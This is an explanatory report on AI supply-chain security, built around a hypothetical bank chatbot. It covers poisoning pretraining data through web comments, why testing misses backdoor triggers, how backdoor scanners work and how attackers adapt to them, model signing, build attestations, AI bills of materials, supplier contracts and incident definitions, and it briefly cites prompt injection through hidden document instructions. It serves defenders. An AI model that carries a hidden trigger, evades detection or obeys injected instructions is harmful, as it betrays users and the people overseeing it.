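An attacker also has to get the documents into the training data. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated the chance of doing this through comments on public web pages. They used saved copies of pages to avoid poisoning real data. About 3.4% of pages had comments, about 72% of the inserted comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those survived quality filters. Multiplying the three rates gives a chance of about 0.13%.

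At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 documents, which is feasible with automated posting. Placing 500,000 documents would take nearly 400 million pages. Graf and colleagues also trained models on comments that favoured one company over a rival, and found that later training removed more of this bias from larger models. This is the opposite of the trend Hu and colleagues found, perhaps because a general preference is easier to overwrite than a rule tied to a trigger.

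Together, these experiments show that a large dataset does not protect a model by diluting the poisoned documents. They do not establish how many poisoned documents an attacker would need to plant a useful backdoor in a leading commercial model, because such models are far larger than any tested here. Someone who wants to attack the bank could more easily fine-tune a backdoor into an existing model and upload it as an improved version.

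### Why ordinary testing misses backdoors

Suppose the chatbot quotes the wrong fee for a fraction p of customers' questions, and testers try n questions chosen at random from the same mix. Each test misses the fault with probability 1 − p, so all n tests miss it with probability (1 − p)^n, and at least one finds it with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 0.1%, 1,000 tests have only a 63% chance of finding the fault, and a 95% chance takes about 3,000 tests. In general, a 95% chance takes roughly 3/p tests.

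Testing is useful for finding ordinary faults because the testers' questions resemble those customers will ask. If none of 3,000 test questions triggers a fault, the bank can be fairly confident that fewer than one customer question in a thousand will.

With a backdoor, p is the fraction of test questions that contain the trigger, and the attacker chooses a trigger that testers are unlikely to use. Suppose it is a sequence of ten random lower-case letters. There are about 141 trillion such sequences, so testers who put a random one in every question would need about 420 trillion tests for a 95% chance of finding the trigger. At a thousand tests a second, that would take over 13,000 years. Testers who use only realistic questions will probably never type the trigger, so p and the chance of detection are both effectively zero, however many tests they run. The attacker knows the trigger and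 can use it on the first try.

The poisoned agents that Hu and colleagues trained show the same gap. On a standard set of requests without the trigger, they never issued the malicious command and performed about as well as clean agents.

Defenders who have a model's weights can look for traces of a backdoor's trigger instead of guessing it. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that prompts a model to reproduce poisoned training examples, which backdoored models tend to memorise. The search is easier because part of a trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor. Microsoft reports good results, with few false alarms, on models with up to 14 billion weights. But the scanner works best when the backdoor always produces the same output, and it cannot check models that customers can use only over the internet.

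Models do not always leak their poisoned examples so readily. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), a backdoored model generated 512 short texts without any prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it.

Attackers can also adapt to a known scanner. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) presents a method that examines a model's weights without running the model. In tests on two small models, it identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, but in none of the 16 cases where the attacker had planned for the method. A scan is still worth running because many attackers will not prepare for it, but a clean result is weak evidence of safety.

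Hu and colleagues think controlling what an agent does is more practical than guaranteeing clean training data. If the bank's chatbot cannot run commands and a person must approve every payment, a hidden trigger can do much less damage.

### Security problems that developers report

In *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, first released in December 2025, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) examined the security problems that developers of AI projects describe. They collected over 2.2 million discussions from Hugging Face and linked GitHub projects and used a trained classifier to pick out 312,868 that seemed to concern security. They then read a sample of 753 and sorted what they found into 32 kinds of problem and 24 kinds of solution, under four themes. One post could mention several problems or solutions.

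| Theme | Mentions of problems | Mentions of solutions | Typical problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| System and software | 945 | 369 | Incompatible files that crash a program |
| External tools and ecosystem | 339 | 289 | Outdated packages with known flaws |
| Model | 164 | 33 | Prompt injection, insecure generated code |
| Data | 77 | 6 | Leaked or contaminated data |

Most of these complaints are about conventional software. The largest group, with 325 mentions, is compatibility faults, which many security specialists would call bugs. Unsafe file loading, including loading pickle files, came up 85 times.

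Developers proposed far fewer solutions to problems with models and data. For models, they mostly suggested rewording prompts or filtering outputs, which does not change the weights. All six data solutions dealt with keeping information confidential, and none addressed poisoned or altered data. The columns do not match exactly, however, because a software fix sometimes solves a model problem. For example, developers proposed better input checks against images designed to deceive a model.

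Poisoning may be more common than the low count for data suggests, because people report only what they notice, and a backdoor that nobody has triggered produces no complaints. The study also covers only open-source projects, from a collection that began in January 2025, before many of the agents now in use existed. Nguyen and colleagues could link 320 of the 312,868 discussions to a CVE number, so anyone who relies on official vulnerability lists will miss most of what developers discuss.

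## Signatures, build records and bills of materials

The bank can get four kinds of evidence about a component it wants to use. A hash shows whether a file has changed since somebody recorded its fingerprint. A signature shows who vouches for the file. A build attestation is a signed statement of how the file was made, for example from which source code and in which pipeline. A bill of materials lists what a product contains. Signatures and attestations supply much of a component's provenance, the record of where it came from, who made it and how.

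People confuse signatures, build records and bills of materials because one often includes another. A developer signs a model by signing a list of hashes, and a good bill of materials contains hashes and is itself signed. But each leaves a different question unanswered.

| Evidence | What the bank learns | What it still does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The file is identical to the one somebody fingerprinted | Who did so, and whether that file was safe |
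| Signature | A particular person or organisation approved this exact file | How they made it, and whether someone had tampered with it before they signed |
| Build attestation | Which source code and pipeline produced the file | Whether malicious code was running in the pipeline |
| Bill of materials | Which models, datasets and packages are inside | Whether the list is complete, and whether the parts are safe |

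### Signing and verifying a model

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has a standard format for model signatures. One signature can cover a set of files, including the weights, configuration files and tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces a model reads (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*). By default, the accompanying tool uses Sigstore, a service that lets developers sign files without having to protect a permanent private key. The steps below follow Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025).

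To sign a model:

1. The developer runs the tool on the folder that holds the model. The tool calculates a hash for each file and puts the file names and hashes in a list called a manifest.
2. The developer logs in with a Google, GitHub or Microsoft account. Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate that ties the signing key to that account.
3. The tool signs the manifest and saves the signature in a separate file, so the model itself does not change.
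4. Sigstore adds the event to a log from which nobody can delete entries.

To verify it:

1. The bank downloads the model and the signature file. It tells the tool which account should have signed the model, and which company runs the login for that account.
2. The tool checks that the signature is valid, that it came from that account and that the log contains it.
3. The tool hashes every file again and compares the results with the manifest. If anyone has changed a single byte, the check fails.

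The bank has to know in advance which account OpenAI signs with. The impostor who uploaded the fake Privacy Filter could have signed it with their own account, and a check against that account would have succeeded. So the bank should get OpenAI's signing identity from somewhere other than the page it is checking.

The log mainly helps developers, who can watch it for signatures they did not make. Google (2025) adds that the log stops an attacker from secretly giving one user a different model from everyone else.

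A model with a valid signature can still be unsafe. A developer who has unknowingly trained a model on poisoned data will sign it as usual, and the signature will verify. Once somebody discovers the poisoning, the bank can use the signature to check whether it has the exact file that the developer is warning about.

A signature covers only the files the developer included. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes attacks through templates and configuration files, which many projects leave unsigned because they expect users to edit them. Signing the whole release and verifying it when the model runs would have prevented these attacks.

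NVIDIA signs all the models it hosts in its catalogue. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype at Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets, that automatically signs each model during upload, using the uploader's Kaggle identity. Signing this way takes uploaders almost no effort, but it does not protect against tampering between training and upload. Mihai Maruseac of Google, who leads the signing project, recommends signing a model when it is trained and verifying it at every use. Automatic signing could also enable impersonation on a site that lets strangers re-register deleted account names, as Hugging Face did. The new owner of a name could sign as the previous owner unless the site ties each identity to something more permanent than the name.

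### Compressed copies of signed models

Developers usually sign the full-size weights, but many people run a compressed copy. Compression, or quantisation, stores each weight less precisely, often in about 4 bits instead of 16, so that the model fits on a cheaper machine. Someone other than the developer usually makes the copy, and that person's signature on it would be valid even if the copy contained a backdoor.

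In principle, the bank could repeat the compression and compare hashes. This is much more practical than repeating the training, but it requires details that publishers leave out. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the 200 most downloaded repositories of compressed GGUF models on Hugging Face. None recorded the full build environment, which includes the compiler, processor type and rounding settings. One reason is that GGUF has no field for this information.

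The result of 0 out of 198 overstates the problem. In a trial with four of the repositories, Liu and Tsai could not reproduce any of the files in a common 4-bit format from the published information alone. After they supplied two missing details, a compiler setting and, for some models, how strongly to compress each part, seven of eight compressed files matched bit for bit on ordinary PC processors. They also found a setting that gave identical files on every platform they tested, with almost no loss of quality, but the main compression software does not use it by default.

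A match would prove that the copy is a faithful compression of the original, but not that the original is safe. An attacker can even design full-size weights that behave well until somebody compresses them.

### Build attestations and the SLSA levels

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework for grading how hard a build attestation is to forge. Its *Build* track has four levels, starting at Level 0, which has no requirements.

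At Level 1, the build pipeline records who built the package, from what source and by what process. This catches honest mistakes, such as a release built from the wrong version of the code, but the record is trivial to forge.

At Level 2, the build runs on a hosted service, and that service signs the build record. This protects against tampering after the build. A thief with a permanent publishing credential, like the one stolen from LiteLLM, can still upload a package from any computer, but the package will lack an attestation from the project's real pipeline. Customers benefit only if the project normally publishes attestations and their own software rejects packages without one.

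At Level 3, the service must also isolate builds from one another and prevent the code it is building from accessing its signing keys. To forge a record, an attacker would have to use a vulnerability that most attackers could not exploit.

These levels cover only the build. Version 1.2, released in November 2025, also grades how a project reviews and approves changes to its source code (SLSA, 2025). Further requirements for build machines and dependencies are still drafts. A separate Sigstore project generates SLSA attestations for models, but an attestation of the training process cannot establish that the training data was clean.

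### What TanStack's build records showed

The malicious TanStack packages came out of the project's real pipeline with valid attestations. According to SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), npm's built-in attestations meet only SLSA Level 2, although several reports described TanStack's as Level 3. The attestations accurately named TanStack's usual build service, repository and release process, so a customer who checked those details would still have installed the malware.

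Reviewing the project's source code would not have helped either. According to TanStack's *Postmortem* (2026), the attackers' proposed change never entered the main code. They emptied and closed the proposal at 11:31 UTC, almost eight hours before the release pipeline loaded the files they had planted in its cache.

The pipeline's ordinary logs did contain a clue. TanStack's release process publishes packages only if its tests pass. The tests failed that evening, so the pipeline skipped its publishing step, but the malware used the token it had stolen to publish new versions directly to npm. GitHub marked both runs as failures, but TanStack had no alert for packages published during a failed run.

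SLSA suggests that such an alert could have shortened the exposure by hours, which seems optimistic. The two runs ended eight and six seconds after their packages started to reach npm, so the alert would have come too late to stop publication. Outsiders spotted the malware quickly anyway. Much of the remaining delay arose because npm does not let maintainers withdraw packages that other packages depend on, so TanStack had to wait for npm's staff. The clue was also partly luck, since TanStack notes that a more careful attacker would not have broken the tests.

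A Level 3 build service would have blocked this route, because it must prevent one build from planting files in a cache that another build uses. An independent rebuild on separate machines can also expose a poisoned package if the builds are reproducible.

### What an AI bill of materials lists

A software bill of materials is a machine-readable inventory of the packages in a program. An AI bill of materials also covers models, datasets and services. The two main formats are CycloneDX, from the security foundation OWASP, and SPDX, from the Linux Foundation.

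In CycloneDX, each item is a component with fields for its name, version, supplier, licence and a standard identifier. A model can also have a model card that describes its architecture, training datasets, test results and known limitations. SPDX has an AI profile with fields for training information, limitations, safety risks, energy use and degree of autonomy, and a companion profile for datasets. SPDX can list a model and a dataset as separate items and link them with a relationship such as "trained on". An organisation can use these links to trace a bad dataset to the models it affects.

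In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a set of minimum elements for such lists. The cybersecurity agencies of all seven countries produced it with the European Commission, so unlike the eight-country guidance, it has backing from inside the EU. It asks for 50 elements:

- ten about the list itself, such as its author, date and signature
- nine about the AI system as a whole, including how data flows between its parts
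- thirteen about each model, including a hash and the earlier model it came from
- ten about each dataset, including its origin, collection method and hash
- two about infrastructure, four about security and two about performance.

If the author of a list cannot access a model file to hash it, they should mark the hash as unknown. The group considered adding a separate element for the system's degree of autonomy, which would help in judging how much damage a compromise could do, but decided not to.

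These elements are voluntary and add to those for ordinary software. Joint guidance on the ordinary elements from the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security and its partners (2026) replaces an American text of 2021 and also covers AI software. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, however, requires many manufacturers to draw up a software bill of materials.

### How complete the lists are

*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) used an OWASP tool to generate and score CycloneDX bills of materials for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. The average score was 54.3 out of 100, and no model scored above 68.7.

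Even 54 overstates how good the lists are, because every list got 20 points for basics such as the name of the format. The fields that describe the model scored much lower.

| Field | Share of lists that include it |
|---|---|
| Licence | 73% |
| Link to source code | 59% |
| Training datasets | 39% |
| Technical limitations | 17% |
| Safety risk assessment | 10% |
| Description with real content | 0.2% |

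Nearly every list had a description, but only 211 of the descriptions were more than placeholders. Software that checks only for empty fields would not detect the placeholders.

The study measures what one tool could extract from public pages, not the lists that suppliers issue to customers, which may be better. Seven model-card fields, including intended use and ethical considerations, were empty in all 97,940 lists. Many developers describe intended uses on their model pages, so the tool probably failed to extract them. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's methods may have affected which fields appear.

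More worryingly for incident response, the fields they counted do not include a file hash or the model's predecessor, so a model could get the top score without either.

### Tracing a compromise within an hour

Suppose the bank's chatbot uses a base model called Heron-8B, a purchased fine-tuning dataset called BankTalk and a library called ServeKit that runs the model. The names and entries are invented, and the hashes are shortened.

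| Entry | Base model | Fine-tuning dataset | Serving library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name and version | Heron-8B, release 2 | BankTalk, March 2026 | ServeKit 3.1.4 |
| Supplier | Heron Labs | Dialogue Data Ltd | ServeKit project |
| Identifier | Hugging Face address and revision | Supplier's catalogue number | PyPI name and version |
| Hash | 7ab0…e1 | c93d…44 | 51fe…0b |
| Origin | Fine-tuned from Heron-8B Base | Web forums and paid writers | Built from public source code |
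| Relationship | Parent of the bank's model | Used to train the bank's model | Included in the chatbot's server software |

The bank also needs an entry for the fine-tuned model it made, with links to Heron-8B and BankTalk. Without this entry, a search for either name would not lead to the chatbot.

At 09:00 the bank learns that ServeKit 3.1.5 contained malware. It searches its stored lists for the package name and, within a few minutes, finds that the running chatbot uses version 3.1.4, not the bad release.

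But a developer may have installed version 3.1.5 on a laptop or build machine the day before, then gone back to 3.1.4. Malware that runs during installation would already have stolen that machine's credentials. The bank spends the rest of the hour searching its download records and the lists from older builds. If it kept only the latest list, it could easily miss the infection. A bill of materials that covered only the product would also omit a compromised build tool such as Trivy, which scanned LiteLLM's code but was not part of the product.

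If the warning is about Heron-8B, the bank can search for the model file's hash. A match means the bank has the bad file, but finding no match does not prove the bank is safe, because fine-tuning or compressing the model changes the hash. The bank therefore also has to follow the links from the original model to every copy and derivative.

The bank can trace a warning about BankTalk straight to its own fine-tuned model. It also wants to know whether Heron Labs used BankTalk to train the base model. Unless Heron Labs has listed its training data, the bank still won't know after an hour and will have to ask.

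The hour starts when the warning arrives, which can be long after the attack. The public vulnerability database OSV published its entry on the TanStack malware (2026) nearly five hours after the first malicious packages appeared. An organisation that relied only on automatic matching against OSV would have had nothing to search for until then.

### The paperwork objection

Sceptics worry that suppliers will fill in these lists to satisfy a customer or regulator and that nobody will use them. The thousands of placeholder descriptions on Hugging Face suggest this worry is justified, and the G7's 50 elements give suppliers many fields to fill in merely for compliance. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group warns that a list does little for security unless organisations connect it to vulnerability scanners and security advisories.

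The lists are most useful just after a compromise becomes public. An organisation without an inventory has to ask every team what it runs, while attackers may already be using stolen credentials. For this purpose, an organisation needs only some of the 50 elements: identifiers, versions, hashes, dates, suppliers, and links between models, datasets and software. Build tools can record most of these automatically. Erfan and colleagues mention a research system, AIBoMGen, that creates and signs a list during training, which should be more reliable than reconstructing one later from a web page.

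It therefore makes sense for a customer to insist on accurate identifiers and links before asking for long descriptions of a model's purpose. The bank can test its own lists by picking a package, dataset or model at random and timing how long staff take to find every system that uses it.

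## International guidance on suppliers and contracts

The bank can check a file's hash itself, but its supplier must agree to provide a list of training datasets or to warn it quickly about a break-in. Since 2023, governments have issued joint advice on what suppliers should offer and what buyers should ask for. The advice is voluntary, so a buyer who wants to rely on it has to write it into a contract.

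### Joint guidance from 2023 to 2025

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and CISA led the first joint guidance, published on 27 November 2023. Agencies from 18 countries endorsed it, according to NCSC's *UK and US develop new global guidelines for AI security*. Contributors included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

NCSC and CISA's *Guidelines for secure AI system development* recommend that suppliers of AI components take responsibility for the security of everyone further down the chain, because customers usually lack the visibility or expertise to judge the risks. If suppliers cannot remove a risk, they should tell customers that they are accepting it and explain how to use the component safely. Buyers should treat downloaded models as untrusted code and hold AI suppliers to the standards they apply to other software. For critical systems, buyers should be ready to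 switch to an alternative.

In April 2024, the US National Security Agency (NSA) published advice for organisations that run AI systems somebody else developed. CISA's *Joint Guidance on Deploying AI Systems Securely* lists partners in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK.

NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) followed in May, with co-authors from Australia, New Zealand and the UK. It sets out ten practices for protecting data. For example, anyone who revises a dataset should sign the revision, and a permanent log should record every change. It also advises buyers to consider requiring a formal certificate that a dataset or model is free from known compromised data.

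The word "known" weakens that certificate considerably, because a developer who has never looked for poisoned data could honestly sign it. The certificate is still worth requesting, because a careful developer will at least check its sources against public warnings, such as the one about LAION-5B, before signing.

### The supply-chain guidance of March 2026

The Australian Cyber Security Centre first published its supply-chain guidance on 16 October 2025, and the eight-country version followed on 5 March 2026. Australia led the work. Both that version and New Zealand's edition, NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, list the other seven countries' agencies as "co-sealing", meaning they endorsed it. The NSA is the only American agency listed, although CISA and the FBI had backed all three earlier texts.

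All eight countries had also endorsed the 2023 guidelines. Ten others endorsed the 2023 guidelines but not the 2026 text: Chile, Czechia, Estonia, France, Germany, Israel, Italy, Nigeria, Norway and Poland. France, the home of Mistral AI, is probably the most important AI producer among them. China, whose open models lead in downloads, endorsed neither text. The European countries that didn't endorse the 2026 text don't necessarily disagree with it, since French, German and Italian agencies helped write the G7's list of minimum elements two months later.

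The three texts of 2023, 2025 and 2026 give similar technical advice, which is to use trusted sources, verify files, record where data came from and plan for incidents. Their audiences differ more. The 2023 guidelines were mainly for providers, while the 2026 guidance also gives buyers a question to ask about each of ten risks. The table paraphrases these questions.

| Component | Risk | Controls advised | Question for the supplier |
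|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Poor quality or bias | Documented collection methods, review before use | Where does the data come from, and how do you check its quality? |
| Training data | Poisoning | Trusted sources, hashes, quarantine and testing on isolated machines | How do you know that nobody has tampered with it? |
| Training data | Attackers extract the data from the finished model | Removing or disguising sensitive details | How do you limit the harm if they succeed? |
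| Model | Malicious code in the saved file | Formats that store only weights, safe loading settings | How do you check a saved model? |
| Model | Altered weights, including backdoors | A register of approved versions, repeated tests, monitoring | How do you know that nobody has changed the model? |
| Model | Malware hidden in the weights | Scanning, or changing the weights to break up the malware | How do you look for hidden malware? |
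| Model | Inputs designed to fool it | Training on hostile inputs, monitoring | How does the model cope with unusual inputs? |
| Software | Flawed or malicious packages | Scanning, signatures, a list of packages, minimal permissions | How do you check your dependencies? |
| Infrastructure and hardware | Flaws in the drivers and firmware of AI chips | Signed drivers, verified start-up, separate management networks | How do you limit the ways in? |
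| Third-party services | A supplier's weak security, unclear responsibilities | Vendor assessments, contract terms, continued monitoring | How do you protect yourself from your own suppliers' poor security? |

A supplier could answer most of these questions with general assurances, so the bank will learn more by asking for information it can check. It could request the source and collection date of each dataset to help check for poisoning, and the hash of the current model and the date of its last change to help check for altered weights.

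Some of the advice also looks weaker in light of research on backdoors. The guidance recommends performance tests to detect a poisoned model, but these tests rarely find a backdoor. It also suggests compressing or fine-tuning a model to disrupt malicious changes. This may break up malware hidden in the weights, but it does not reliably remove a backdoor.

### The ETSI standard and NIST's draft profile

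The ETSI standard gives similar advice in a form an auditor can check. It has 13 principles that cover an AI system from design to disposal. Each principle has provisions, which use "shall" for a requirement and "should" for a recommendation. A companion document explains how to assess whether a system conforms.

Several of the requirements concern suppliers. An organisation that uses an external component must assess the component's risks and rerun evaluations on any released model it intends to use. If the organisation chooses a poorly documented model, it must justify the choice in writing and share the explanation with users. Developers must publish hashes for the model components they release.

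However, the provisions that would help a customer most during an incident are only recommendations. Developers and operators "should" help users contain an incident and agree the process in contracts. A supplier could therefore meet every requirement in the standard without promising customers this help, so customers have good reason to get the promise written into the contract.

Estonia adopted the ETSI standard on 31 December 2025. The national catalogue entry lists no linked EU directive or regulation, so a company probably cannot use conformity with the standard as automatic proof that it complies with the AI Act.

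NIST's Cyber AI Profile is a preliminary draft that applies the institute's general Cybersecurity Framework to three areas: securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile* explains that the draft has tables for the framework's six functions (govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover) and gives each security outcome a proposed priority from 1 to 3.

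NIST released this preliminary draft in December 2025 and received more than 1,400 comments, according to NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026). It planned to publish a fuller draft during 2026. In mid-November the project page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, still gave the status as "Reviewing Comments". (The "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* traces to an executive order of 29 September.)

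The NIST profile is voluntary and unfinished, but a legal commentary, Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, suggests that regulators and plaintiffs could use it as a benchmark for reasonable security. A contract that requires a supplier to "follow the NIST profile" would be vague while the text is still changing. The bank could instead cite a dated version of the ETSI standard and list the recommendations it wants to make compulsory.

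### The Mixpanel incident

OpenAI used the analytics company Mixpanel to study how people navigated its developer website. On 8 November 2025, Mixpanel detected a text-message phishing campaign, according to a company notice quoted in Security Affairs' *OpenAI data may have been exposed after a cyberattack*. OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) reports that Mixpanel learned on 9 November that an attacker had exported a dataset about OpenAI's users.

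Mixpanel told OpenAI that it was investigating, but did not share the dataset until 25 November, 16 days after learning of the theft. OpenAI published its notice the next day and began contacting the people affected. The data included names, email addresses, approximate locations and account IDs, which a criminal could use to write convincing phishing messages. It did not include passwords, conversations or the keys that customers' software uses to reach OpenAI's models. In December, OpenAI clarified that the incident had also affected a limited number of ChatGPT users, whom it had already notified.

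It is better for a contract to set two deadlines, one for the supplier's first warning and another for the details the customer needs to act on. Only requiring notice within 48 hours, for example, might not have helped OpenAI much, because Mixpanel could have met that deadline with its first warning while OpenAI still had no list of affected users. OpenAI has not published the date of that warning.

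OpenAI's own customers were one step further down the supply chain. Even if the bank's contract had required OpenAI to report a breach within 48 hours of learning of it, the bank could still have waited more than two weeks for notice. The 48 hours would not have started while only Mixpanel knew what the attacker had taken.

A bill of materials for OpenAI's models probably would not have listed Mixpanel either, because Mixpanel was not part of the models. The bank therefore also needs a list of the companies that handle its data or its employees' account details.

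OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel, began wider security reviews of its suppliers and raised its requirements for all of them.

### What a supplier contract needs

The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises buyers to ensure that suppliers report incidents "upon discovery", but does not suggest a deadline in hours, so the bank has to choose one that leaves it time to report to regulators. The deadline should run from when the supplier has good reason to suspect an incident, since confirmation can take weeks. To avoid too many false alarms, the bank can limit the duty to incidents that may affect its data, its credentials or a model it uses.

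The bank will also need the supplier's logs. It has its own record of conversations with the chatbot, but if it uses a hosted model, only the provider knows which version answered and which of its staff had access to the bank's data. The contract should specify these records and how long the provider will keep them. ETSI requires operators to keep logs for investigations but sets no minimum period. A few weeks would be too short, because a stolen credential or a backdoor may go unnoticed for months.

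Logs are of limited use without someone who can explain them. The supplier should agree to name a contact, answer questions from the bank's investigators, and preserve evidence before it rebuilds an infected machine. It may refuse to hand over raw logs that contain other customers' data. In that case, an outside investigator could review all the logs and share with the bank only what concerns it.

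A change to a hosted model can invalidate the bank's earlier tests. The ETSI standard recommends that developers offer previews and versioned connections, which let a customer stay on a named version while it tests the next one. The contract should give the bank enough notice to repeat its tests. It should also cover changes to the model's standing instructions, its safety filters and any backup model, such as the general model in the hospital example. The supplier will reasonably want an exception for urgent security fixes, which it would explain afterwards.

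The supplier should have to bind any subcontractor that handles the bank's data to all these duties, and tell the bank before adding a new one.

Finally, the bank should be able to leave the supplier after a serious breach, recover its data and get written confirmation that the supplier has deleted its copies. If the supplier fine-tuned a model for the bank but will not release the weights, the bank should keep its training data and test questions so that it can repeat the work elsewhere. A bank with only one model behind its chatbot would also need the supplier to keep the service running during the move, unlike OpenAI, which could remove an analytics tool without interrupting its main service.

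The Australian guidance also suggests terms such as audit rights, limits on using the customer's data for training, and control over where the supplier stores that data.

### What buyers know about their suppliers

*Securing the AI Supply Chain: Risks, Realities and Resilience* is a March 2026 study by the University of Oxford's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre and Plexal, a British innovation company. (An unrelated study of developers' discussions has the same main title.) The researchers asked organisations how well they knew their AI supply chains. They surveyed 18 people from 13 organisations, held a workshop for 17 people in September 2025 and reviewed existing research.

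Of the survey's 18 respondents, 14 (78%) reported that their organisation had limited or partial visibility of its AI supply chain, and five (28%) that their organisation had changed vendors because of problems with trust or compliance. The sample is small and some respondents worked for the same organisation, so the percentages are weak evidence about companies in general.

The participating organisations included Microsoft, Cisco, BAE Systems and Lloyds Banking Group, all of which have far more security staff than a typical buyer. If people at such organisations cannot see their whole supply chain, those at smaller ones presumably see even less of theirs.

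The study also identified 11 "grey zones" where control or accountability is unclear. One is hosted models, because the customer has little oversight of their training data. Another is employees' unofficial use of AI tools, which no supplier contract will cover if the organisation does not know about it. Participants found it hard to get assurance from suppliers, partly because metrics and standards were lacking. The study concluded that providers and users of AI share responsibility for risk only to a limited extent.

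### Whether the recommended controls work

The evidence is best for narrow technical controls, where it shows which attack the control stopped and how. LiteLLM's pinned Docker image protected the customers who used it, and restricted loaders block a known way of running code from a model file.

There is much less evidence for the guidance as a whole. The Australian Cyber Security Centre supports its advice with examples of attacks and with surveys of how many organisations have suffered them. These show that the risks are real, but they do not compare organisations that follow the advice with those that do not. The agency also acknowledges that it can be hard to verify how well AI security tools work, and tells users to assess the tools themselves.

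A fair comparison would be difficult. Organisations that follow the guidance probably have better security teams anyway, so a lower incident rate would not prove that the guidance caused it. They may also report more incidents because they detect more.

Contract terms are even harder to evaluate because most contracts are private. A notification clause should shorten the delay before customers hear about a break-in, though it cannot prevent one. Researchers could measure that delay if companies routinely published the dates when they and their suppliers learned of each incident. OpenAI's notice gives some of these dates.

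For now, it seems sensible to adopt cheap controls that block known attacks, and to ask for more evidence before paying for elaborate ones. For example, the Australian guidance describes training several models on different data and comparing their outputs, but says this may be impractical for lower-risk uses.

### Why small buyers may not get these terms

There is little direct evidence about which terms small buyers obtain, but they would likely struggle to negotiate their own. A provider with thousands of customers on one hosted model will not want to give each of them a different notice period or its own audit. It may make an exception for a large bank, but a small firm's fees might not even cover the cost of negotiating one, and the provider would lose little if the firm left.

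Small firms also have less of the expertise needed to recognise when a supplier's answers to those ten questions are evasive. The Australian Cyber Security Centre labels its guidance as being for large organisations and government, so small businesses may not be its intended readers.

The developer of a free model usually has no contract with the people who download it. ETSI acknowledges that some of its provisions for developers apply less to open-source models. An organisation that wants promises about a free model may have to pay a company to host or support it.

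Independent certification could help small buyers, because one assessment against the ETSI standard can serve all of a supplier's customers. Buyers could also negotiate together through a trade association. A law that set minimum contract terms would cover more buyers than either, including those who would not think to ask for such terms.

A small firm can take some precautions without needing the supplier's agreement, such as comparing several providers' standard terms before choosing one, keeping a second model ready and sending the provider as little personal data as possible. If the firm removes customers' names and account numbers before its chatbot calls a hosted model, a break-in at the provider will expose less customer data, even if the provider takes weeks to report it.

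## What counts as an AI security incident and what a report should contain

A contract that requires a supplier to report incidents to a bank works only if both agree on what an incident is. If a scan finds a backdoor in a model before anyone uses it, the supplier might think its security team succeeded and there is nothing to report, but the bank would want to know where the model came from and who else has it.

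### Incidents, hazards and near misses

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defines an AI incident by its harm to the outside world. As Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) explain in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, the development, use or malfunction of an AI system must lead, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm:

- injury or damage to people's health
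- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to such harm. A near miss is narrower, because it requires a specific event that could have caused harm but did not.

A security incident harms the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system or its data, even if no one outside the organization is harmed. It often begins with an attack, which the international standard ISO/IEC 27000 defines as an attempt to destroy, expose, alter, disable or steal an asset, or to access or use it without authorization. Attacks can fail, so not every attack causes an incident.

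| Term | Example at the bank |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | The chatbot can mistake text in a customer's document for an instruction |
| Attack | A fraudster uploads a document with hidden instructions |
| Near miss | A filter removes the instructions before the chatbot reads them |
| Security incident | The chatbot obeys and reveals another customer's balance |
| AI hazard | The bank lets the chatbot make payments that nobody checks |
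| AI incident | A customer loses money |

The term "hazard" can be interpreted broadly. The OECD's online AI Incidents Monitor includes an entry on OpenAI's decision to dissolve its Preparedness team, which watched for catastrophic risks. *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) argues that losing the team plausibly makes future incidents more likely. That may be true, but a duty to report every such decision would be unworkable. It would be more practical to ask companies to report near misses.

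### Security and safety

In a typical security incident, someone harms the AI system, whereas in a safety incident the system causes the harm. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Predictable Paths* that security reports therefore need more information about the attacker than safety reports do.

If a thief copies the bank's model, other companies need to know how the thief got in and what traces to look for in their own logs. If the chatbot gives thousands of customers bad advice about their debts, a useful report would cover what the customers asked, how many followed the advice and why the bank's tests missed the problem.

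The timing of publication can differ too. Customers who have received bad advice should hear about it quickly, but publishing the details of a security flaw before a fix exists may help other attackers.

### Four hard cases

Suppose the bank downloads a poisoned model and finds the backdoor before anyone uses it. The bank has had a near miss, because the model did no harm there. But if an attacker tampered with an honest developer's training data, the developer has had a security incident. The bank should report the backdoor whether or not the developer was attacked, because other organisations may already be running the same file.

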